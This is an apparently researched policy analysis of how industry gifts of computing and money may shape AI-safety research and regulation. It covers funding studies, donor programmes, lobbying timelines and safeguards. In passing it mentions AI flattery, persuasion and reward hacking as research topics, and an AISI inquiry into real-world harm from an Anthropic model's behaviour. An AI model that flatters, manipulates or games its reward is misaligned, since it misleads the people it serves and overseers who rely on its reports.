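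In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research council to study smoking and health. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and supported research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had helped.

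To find out how widely technology companies fund academics, the Abdalla brothers searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They looked for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible shares who had received money, counting first none and then all of the unknown cases as funded.

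| Faculty | Money from the companies | None | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

If support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships, also count, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some tie to industry.

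The 58% figure for ethics researchers is based on 33 people at four elite universities, and it counts anyone who received even one award at any point in their career. The share was the same for AI researchers in general, so the table gives no evidence that companies singled out people who study ethics.

The larger gap in the evidence is whether the money influenced the people who received it. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the 19 recipients' writing with that of the other 14, or anyone's work before and after a first award. Their evidence of influence consists of individual cases. Leaked documents showed Google telling its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", and a former member of its policy staff described using a professor to influence policy. These cases show that such things happen, but not how often. Mohamed Abdalla had himself interned at Google, and part of his funding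 came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry, so he would count as having a tie by the paper's broader measure.

The brothers argued that the incentives distort research, without accusing the companies of intending this. They pointed out that Google had reasoned in much the same way when it questioned a critical group's work because Oracle, a competitor, was paying for it. Intent is hard to establish without a company's internal files. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* makes this point about research on second-hand smoke. Millions of pages of tobacco industry documents later became public, but no comparable collection exists for AI companies.

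The tobacco comparison put many readers off. Academics at one conference rejected Abdalla and Abdalla's paper as "conspiratorial" (Williams 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*). Abdalla and Abdalla conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking, and that critics often need a company's permission to study its systems. They kept the comparison partly because it provoked a reaction. Earlier readers had assured them that peer review would catch any bias, although medical journals also had peer review.

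AI safety research also differs from tobacco research because AI developers can often fix the flaws that outsiders discover, which gives them a reason to pay people to look. Tobacco companies could not make cigarettes safe, so every honest finding about cancer hurt them. The comparison is closer when the honest finding would be that a profitable model should not be sold at all.

Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that many academics worry about the problem, but that the first to refuse the money loses it while everyone else keeps theirs. He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but doubted that it would happen. Britain's Alignment Project is fairly close to such a body for one field, except that its funders may score applications.

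### What drug trials show about results

Medical researchers have tested many times whether funding influences research. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs are often uniform enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials.

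Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harm, which is too few to support a conclusion.

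The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

Some of the bias may come from the choice of question, before a trial begins. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind can fail to reveal that a competitor's drug works better. A safety test that compares a new AI model only with the developer's previous one would have the same weakness.

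*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9, which looks far larger than Cochrane's figures but is not directly comparable with them. All the trials it compared had some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Expressed as a risk ratio, the measure Cochrane uses, that difference is only 1.15.

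Industry sponsorship does not always inflate results. In animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, independent researchers measured larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sponsored studies may have measured smaller benefits because a company needs to know whether a drug works when deciding whether to pay for human trials.

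None of these ratios can be applied to donated computing. A drug trial compares a product with an alternative, and the sponsor hopes for a particular result, whereas a theorem about oversight of AI systems may favour no company. A team that trains its own small model on donated GPUs is also not testing the donor's product. The closest parallel to a drug trial is a team that uses a donor's free credits to evaluate the donor's model.

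### Topics in food, health and social media research

No figure comparable to the 1.27 exists for research questions. The University of Sydney (2018) summarised a review of 36 articles on industry's influence over research agendas in various fields. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research that could lead to something it could sell. This count indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't measure its size.

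Food companies provide one of the clearer examples. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, in a sample of projects they sponsored, 40% looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food. These percentages alone can't show how much of the imbalance the sponsors caused. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that other researchers have found no significant skew in universities' agendas. Earlier work on both sides relied on case studies, or on asking researchers and administrators, who may not notice what has influenced them.

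*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie was apparent from the article itself in only 20% of cases.

The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which involves experiments with false headlines, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. That pattern would suit a company that would rather discuss its users' behaviour than its product's design. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed researchers' interests or chosen researchers whose interests already suited them.

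The researchers also found that articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as those without, counting citations, news coverage, policy documents and social media. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more of the articles studied almost always had an industry tie, and about a third of the academic editors who decided what to publish had one too. This does not prove that company support advances careers, because companies may also choose researchers who are already successful. Still, a legislator who called the best-known experts on social media would mostly reach people with industry ties.

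*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) goes further, arguing that industry is already manipulating research on information technology and that existing safeguards are inadequate. The later data fit this claim, but they also fit a more innocent explanation, that companies and prominent academics share interests. Two of the paper's four researchers disclosed that they are affiliated with a research centre that has received money and Azure credits from Microsoft.

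### Whittaker's argument: dependence without a grant

All these studies look for a link between a company and a particular researcher. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that companies can influence a whole field without such a link. She attributed the celebrated advances of the preceding decade mainly to concentrated data and computing power, not to scientific breakthroughs. A few companies hold those resources, so academics who want to work on modern AI depend on those companies, whether or not they have ever applied for a grant. This gives the companies influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it.

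Whittaker compared this with the Cold War, when the US military's dominance shaped what academics studied and those who dissented suffered for it. *Capital and CHI* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument about research on how people use computers and calls the problem "technological capture". The objection that Nvidia's British gift may produce benchmarks suited to Nvidia's own tools is a narrower version of the same worry.

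If Whittaker is right, comparing grant recipients with other researchers will miss most of industry's effect on the choice of research questions. Suppose dependence on large commercial models draws 30 of every 100 academics away from other subjects, whether or not they receive grants, and grants draw away another five of every 100 recipients. Recipients and non-recipients would then differ by only five in 100.

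Her argument is hard to test for the same reason, since there is no AI field without large companies to compare with. Evidence on computing power and citations partly supports it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers on large general-purpose models and receive more citations, although some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and reports that the computing power researchers said they used varied with their topic but explained little of how often others cited their papers.

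Academics can evidently do influential work without a large cluster, which weakens the strongest form of Whittaker's argument somewhat. The effect is limited because published papers leave out projects that people abandoned because they lacked computing power, and a team that uses few GPUs may still be studying a model that a company trained.

### What companies and universities study about AI safety

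What companies' own researchers study gives some idea of what donors might prefer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a proportional share of the credit.

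Safety made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). But company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems after release, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

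That gap looks small, and the individual topics are more revealing. The percentages in this table are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
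| Hallucinations, coding errors and factual errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Misinformation got about a third as much attention from company researchers as from academics, while hallucinations and errors got twice as much. A customer who receives wrong answers may cancel a subscription, whereas the harm from misinformation falls largely on other people. This pattern fits the theory that companies underfund research on harms to third parties. However, the numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in other words. Companies may also study these harms without publishing the results.

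Strauss and colleagues blame the concentration on alignment research on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But a difference between two research agendas does not show which is better, and someone who thinks loss of control over AI is the greatest danger would call this concentration sensible. Alignment research is also no longer purely speculative, since in October 2026 AISI examined real-world harm from an Anthropic model's behaviour.

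The comparison also does not show what happens to people who accept donations, because Strauss and colleagues compared employers. Their own project received money from the Omidyar Network, a donor to the NAIRR pilot, and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which backs the AI Safety Fund, but they criticised the leading AI companies. If donors' priorities do influence recipients, the comparison suggests that academics who accept computing power from companies will move towards alignment, testing and accuracy, and away from misinformation and medical uses.

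### Citations of papers with company funding

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, come closer to measuring grants because they used the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. They examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% had industry funding. Those papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

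The paper's medians are a fairer and more reliable comparison than its most quotable figure, that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. As a group grows, a paper needs more citations to count, so the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. Dividing one by the other therefore favours the smallest group, which here is the industry-funded one.

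The evidence for greater "insularity" is also weaker than the title suggests. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with none. The differences in subject matter were slight. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers.

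Gnewuch and Ruas do not claim that company money caused the extra citations. Companies may choose the best teams, or the money may pay for better experiments. Their data end in 2022, before the NAIRR pilot began, and do not separate computing from cash.

### Research on donated computing itself

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing, including NAIRR and schemes run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted. Seven published at most the number of awards, with nothing about how much recipients used them or what resulted.

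An award may also go unused for reasons unrelated to the donor. Lavinda, a chemist, received a 25-seat workspace for her research group and asked her university for permission to use it, which its policy required even for free tools. Eighteen days later she had received only an automated ticket. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows why researchers should check whether an award was used before they look for its influence, since an unused award can't change a group's research agenda.

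Lavinda did not study what recipients worked on, and nobody appears to have compared recipients of donated computing power with similar applicants whom the programmes turned down. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether such gifts change which questions researchers study.

### A study that could find out

NAIRR's records would be a good place to start. By April 2025 it had approved about 350 of more than 600 requests, and reviewers had assessed the proposals before any machine was assigned. The programme publishes the approved projects. Researchers would need confidential access to the other requests, along with the reviewers' assessments, the resources each applicant requested and the reasons for each decision.

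Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants helps separate the effect of funding from changes that would have happened anyway. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compares winners of research grants with an equal number of the best applicants who lost. Among Dutch psychologists, the winners' publications rose by 52% from the period before the decision to the period after it, and the best losers' rose by 51%. Looking only at the winners might have led someone to credit the grants with nearly all of the increase. In a European programme for young biologists, by contrast, winners' output rose by 29% and that of the best losers by 1%.

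The study should pick its unsuccessful applicants by the reviewers' assessments, because picking them by later success would distort the comparison. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes how a US stimulus law allowed the national heart institute to fund 165 projects below its usual cut-off, alongside 458 above it. A large new donation of computing power could create a similar group of borderline winners, which would also provide useful evidence.

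Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants would show the effect of having more computing power, but not the effect of the donor, because a team with free GPUs will attempt larger experiments no matter who provides them. To isolate the donor's influence, the study must also include projects that received public machines. NAIRR has many of these, and its matching committee sometimes moves a project because the requested resource is full. The fairest comparison would be between projects that ended up on a company's machines for that reason and similar projects that ended up on public ones. The study would have to exclude gifts reserved for particular topics, such as OpenAI's safety credits, because their terms dictate the subject.

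People who did not know which group a project belonged to would then classify each researcher's papers for three years before and after the decision. They would record the topic, whether the work tested a donor's product and whether the findings were unfavourable. The donor's effect is the change among recipients of donated computing minus the change among recipients of public computing:

effect = (donated after − donated before) − (public after − public before)

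Suppose the share of papers that test a donor's product falls from 20% to 12% among researchers using donated machines, and from 20% to 17% among those using public ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, a drop of five percentage points.

An effect that small would be hard to detect with the 172 industry-supplied and 266 government-supplied projects that NAIRR had by March 2025. If half the researchers on public machines were still pursuing their original question two years later, the share on donated machines would have to be about 14 percentage points higher or lower for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 50 projects in each group, which may be optimistic for AI safety, the gap would have to be about 28 points. Finding no effect in NAIRR alone would rule out only large effects, so several programmes would need to pool their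 records.

Allocation records also don't show the questions that applicants were too cautious to propose. A programme could test for this self-censorship by inviting researchers to submit short outlines, telling a random half that the donor would see them and the other half that only independent reviewers would. If fewer outlines from the first group proposed testing the donor's products, the likely reason would be that those researchers expected the donor to see their outlines.

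Nvidia's British gift is well suited to both methods because no one seems to have received any of it yet. Whoever allocates the computing could draw lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally, then track both the winners and the losers. This would be easy to arrange, but only before the first awards.

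## The pledges beside the donors' regulatory interests

Nobody has run such a study yet, so the best guide to how much influence each donor could have is the arrangements. The table covers the same five questions for every case.

| Case | What donors give | Who allocates it | Whose technology | Terms | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Computing, credits and model access, about $57 million | Reviewers, then a committee that includes the donors | Several donors' and the government's | Up to 12 months a project; results must be public | Industry resources for 172 projects by March 2025 |
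| Genesis Mission | AI tools and credits, $2.4 billion | Unclear for company credits | Mostly the donors' | Five years for Nvidia, three for Anthropic; no guaranteed capacity | Some model access; no usage figures |
| Alignment Project | Mostly money, plus up to £5 million of Amazon credits | Expert panel and selection board; funders may score finalists | Grantees' choice, except for credits | Publication rules vary by funder | Awards to 60 projects |
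| AI Safety Fund | Money, more than $10 million | The donors' association | Grantees' choice | Size of each grant unpublished | Two rounds of grants |
| Nvidia's British pledge | Computing, $250 million | Undecided | Nvidia's chips and safety software | Unsettled when Nvidia made the pledge | Nothing announced |
| Isambard-AI | Nothing; the government paid £225 million to build it | UKRI, and AISI for its own share | Nvidia's chips | Up to 12 months; the government can pause access | About 1,000 projects in the first year |
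| CalCompute | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided | The law permits donations | Nothing |

The two largest gifts, to the Genesis Mission and to British safety research, have the fewest settled terms. Donors have the most control over the AI Safety Fund, which is also the smallest programme that has paid anything out.

### What the donors ask governments for

US companies must report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying, which issues they raise and which offices they contact. They do not have to say what they asked for. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying from January to March and named five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress or the executive branch. They lobbied on export controls and on three bills about AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some exports,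 and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.

Nvidia also lobbied the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, on AI, quantum computing and energy. It did not report lobbying the department on export controls, but it reported lobbying the White House science office on both subjects. In October that office presented the mission's progress at the summit where Nvidia pledged $1 billion, according to a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”，深度参与“创世纪计划* (2026). Officials in the science office may therefore hear from Nvidia about both its gift and export rules. They advise on those rules, but the Commerce Department writes them.

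OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. It puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. The stated value of the three companies' Genesis pledges is 36 times that total, although the pledges will probably cost them much less than their stated value.

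The older technology companies spend similar amounts on lobbying. Amazon reported about $4.4 million for the second quarter, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2.7 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Their common subjects were trade, China, taxes and export controls. AI developers also lobbied on competition law, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

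Responses to public consultations are more informative because companies have to state a position. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI and Google both wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for more government testing of AI models.

The donors' regulatory interests therefore differ. The GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia and AMD offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Cloud companies that buy those chips, including other donors, stood to gain from it. Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill in December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) attributed the omission to Nvidia's lobbying. Anthropic had also lobbied on the act that year, according to Axios' *Meta tops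 spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Donors also back opposing sides in elections. AI developers and industry leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reported that groups backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

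It is harder in Britain to find out what companies ask for, because the statutory lobbying register covers consultants but not a company's own staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have an interest in whether Parliament passes an AI law. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI's testing was still voluntary in late 2026. Such a law would affect Nvidia less, since it mainly sells chips. Its larger British interests are data centres and start-ups that use its hardware.

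Companies could also influence rules by flooding officials with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

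That result is less reassuring about gifts than about comments. If universities supply much of the research that regulators read, a donor that influenced what academics study could affect that research without writing any of it. Counting citations would not reveal this influence, because the research would be credited to a university.

### The pledges and policy decisions in order

The timeline includes commercial investments where they were part of the same company's dealings with a government.

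| Date | Gifts and investments | Regulation and procurement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the AI Safety Fund | The US tightens chip export controls; Biden orders the NAIRR pilot and new reporting by large AI developers |
| January 2024 | The NAIRR pilot opens | |
| July 2024 | | Britain's new government promises a law on the most powerful AI models |
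| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| July 2025 | The Alignment Project launches | The US Senate votes 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws; OpenAI signs an agreement with the British government |
| September 2025 | Nvidia and its partners announce up to £11 billion of British data centres | SB 53 becomes law in California |
| December 2025 | 24 organisations sign Genesis agreements | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act; Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China and tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws; New York enacts the RAISE Act |
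| February 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft join the Alignment Project | |
| June 2026 | AMD announces up to £2 billion for Britain | A draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years |
| July 2026 | Genesis partners commit more than $800 million | |
| September 2026 | | A draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models; six companies sign a White House accord |
| October 2026 | Eleven companies pledge $2.4 billion to Genesis; Nvidia pledges $250 million to British safety research | Anthropic agrees a 40% discount for US governments |
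| November 2026 | | The US issues new limits on remote access to AI chips |
| December 2026 | | The RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal override could cancel such duties, or replace them with weaker or stronger ones. The House draft came from a Democrat and a Republican, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Senate draft also included a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

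By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything before the elections except a weak measure on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House instead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding". Nine days later, four of the signatories were among the five largest donors to the Genesis Mission.

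### Why the dates prove little

Many other sequences would look as suspicious as that one. If decisions affecting AI companies came at random, once a month on average, and a pledge counted as suspicious when it fell within two weeks of one, about 60% of pledges would look suspicious by chance. With two decisions a month, the share would be 84%. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, which excludes export rules, state laws, contracts and decisions in other countries.

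A handful of pledges is too few to overcome this problem. If six out of six pledges fell close to a decision, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 5% with one decision a month, but more than a third with two. Researchers would also need to choose which decisions count before looking at the pledges, because anyone who searches after seeing a pledge will find a decision near it.

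Many of these dates have ordinary explanations. Eleven companies announced pledges on 8 October because the White House held a science summit that day, so their timing counts as a single coincidence. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project at the end of an international AI summit in India, AMD chose London Tech Week for its announcement, and Nvidia's £11 billion plan coincided with Trump's state visit to Britain.

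A company may also announce a gift months after deciding to make it. It could tell officials about the gift in July, while they were still drafting an accord, and announce it in October. Press releases would not show this, but internal emails or meeting records might.

There is also reason for suspicion regardless of a pledge's timing. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described a general strategy of record spending on lobbying, visits to the White House and frequent flattery. A large pledge at a presidential event would fit that strategy whatever Congress was considering that week. It would earn general goodwill, and officials could return the favour in ways that nobody could link to a particular gift.

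### What changed after the October pledges

If the Genesis pledges led to lenient treatment, President Trump's position might have softened afterwards. He had already promised on 29 September not to "stifle" AI, Basu reported. He announced a federal AI task force on 4 October, and in early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

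On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust", and opposition to globalist regulation would leave room for strong American rules. In both versions Trump went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so the speech was hostile to strict regulation. The position was much the same as before the pledges, and the gifts therefore produced no obvious change.

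In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced American chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. The rule went against the interests of the two largest donors, Nvidia and AMD, which had pledged $1.5 billion between them weeks before. Nvidia had lobbied on a bill with a similar aim earlier in the year.

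This is evidence, though not very strong, against a simple exchange of gifts for weaker export controls. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been involved in an alleged espionage scandal, and Huang had left the company. Business Standard reported that this had emboldened members of Congress who want stricter controls. The rule might never have appeared without the scandal, or Nvidia's goodwill might have made it less harsh.

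### Donors that supported regulation

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before it became law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act while asking for federal legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight, which conflicts with its quotation from Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of regulation, who said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

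Support for a law can still be self-interested. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a former congressional staffer who said that a large company may want the law to require what the company already does. Its own costs then hardly change, while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this explanation, because the company had published a safety framework two years before the law required one. Other interviewees thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first, or that they supported rules on practices that had made a competitor unpopular.

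None of these explanations involves donated computing. A donor that supports regulation may still have political motives for its gifts, but its support shows that the gifts cannot all be meant to secure the same policy.

### An interview study of regulatory capture

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, as the NAIRR pilot was opening. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at US civil society organisations, and four with think-tank staff from the European Union and Britain. The team did not invite anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

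By their definition, regulatory capture occurs only when industry influence, acting through a particular channel, causes a policy outcome against the public interest. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six most common answers and the channel that most resembles a donation.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
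|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, measures or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often at private or social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts or famous executives | 7 |
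| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which then influences officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give politicians or officials money or other benefits | 4 |

Another interviewee did not think donations were a leading channel of influence yet but expected them to become one. The main example of such donations was election money from Andreessen Horowitz. Donated computing fits better under academic capture. On that subject, experts said that universities depend on companies for the machines needed to study large models. One feared that this dependence would lead to research useful to the owner of the infrastructure. Another pointed out that a company does not have to change anyone's mind, because it can support people who already agree with it.

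These answers suggest the risk lies more in whose research reaches officials than in a secret bargain over a rule. But 17 opinions cannot measure the size of any effect, and showing people a list of channels probably influenced which ones they mentioned. The interviews also took place before the large pledges and before California and New York passed their laws.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors. The voluntary accord of September 2026 resembles the outcome the majority feared, but it would count as capture only if industry influence produced it and it harmed the public.

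### Has a gift changed a decision?

Nobody has publicly traced a regulatory decision to one of these computing gifts. The clearest policy win for a donor, the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, came ten months before Nvidia's October pledges, and reporters attributed it to lobbying.

A match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture either, as Tran and colleagues note, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The White House accord suited several donors, but lobbying, election spending, rivalry with China and Trump's own views all pushed in the same direction. Any effect of the gifts would be a small addition to these, and nobody could isolate it using public records.

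The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no favours were given, because such favours would leave few traces. In their foundation studies, Bertrand and colleagues found patterns only by comparing hundreds of companies over many years. More convincing evidence of a favour would be a message linking a gift to a decision, or a record of officials overruling their staff's advice to benefit a donor.

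### Safeguards and how the cases measure up

Because motives are hidden and effects are hard to detect, programmes need rules that work whatever the donor intends. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more transparency, stronger ethics requirements and procedural safeguards. Seven protections matter most for donated computing.

A government body should have legal authority before it accepts a gift. US agencies normally need permission from Congress, because private backers could otherwise pay for things that Congress had declined to fund. Agencies must pass any money they receive to the Treasury unless a law exempts them, and they generally cannot accept voluntary services except in emergencies. The Secretary of Energy may accept gifts of property for the department's work. Cloud credits and engineers' time look more like services, but the national laboratories can accept services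 and staff from companies under cooperative research agreements. If a company gives computing directly to a university, most of these limits do not apply, because the government never receives it.

Published agreements let outsiders check the price used to calculate a donation's stated value and any conditions on the research. Independent allocation keeps a donor from choosing the projects, and a choice of vendors lets researchers repeat their work on other systems. Freedom to publish lets researchers report findings that embarrass the donor. A body that tests a company's models should not also raise money from it. Researchers also need to know that their computing will last until the end of a project, even if the donor changes its mind. The table leaves out Isambard-AI because it has no donor.

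| Safeguard | NAIRR pilot | Genesis Mission | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Nvidia's British pledge | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Probably sound | Depends on the agency and agreement | Probably sound | Not needed | Probably sound | Written into law |
| Published agreements | Summaries | Mostly totals | Some amounts missing | Combined total only | None yet | Not required |
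| Independent allocation | Mostly | Unclear | Mostly | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| Choice of vendor | Good | Fairly good | Good for cash | Good | Poor | Undecided |
| Freedom to publish | Required | Unclear | Varies | Unclear | Undecided | Undecided |
| Testing kept apart from fundraising | Yes | Weak | No | Not applicable | Yes, so far | Mostly |
| Terms if a donor withdraws | Weak | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Undecided | Good, if the state builds its own platform |

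NAIRR is the best of the programmes that have delivered donated computing. Its main weaknesses are the donors' seats on the matching committee and the lack of protection when a company's service ends. Letting donors confirm their capacity in writing, without seeing the proposals, would fix much of the first problem.

The Genesis Mission has a weak score on separation because the Department of Energy has several roles. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, while other parts of the department buy donors' machines and accept their gifts. The department is large enough to keep these jobs in different offices, and it could publish rules on what information those offices may share.

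AISI's conflict between testing and fundraising is more direct. The AI Safety Fund scores badly on independence but matters less to regulation, since the Forum does not claim to be a public body. The Fund's grants would be more credible if outside reviewers made the final decisions and the Forum published the amounts.

Strict conditions could put some donors off. A company may reasonably want to know that researchers will use its gift well, and may refuse to let unknown applicants run experiments on its newest model. But NAIRR attracted 28 outside partners even though it requires its users to make their results public. A donation is also worth much less to safety research if the donor insists on a veto over publication.

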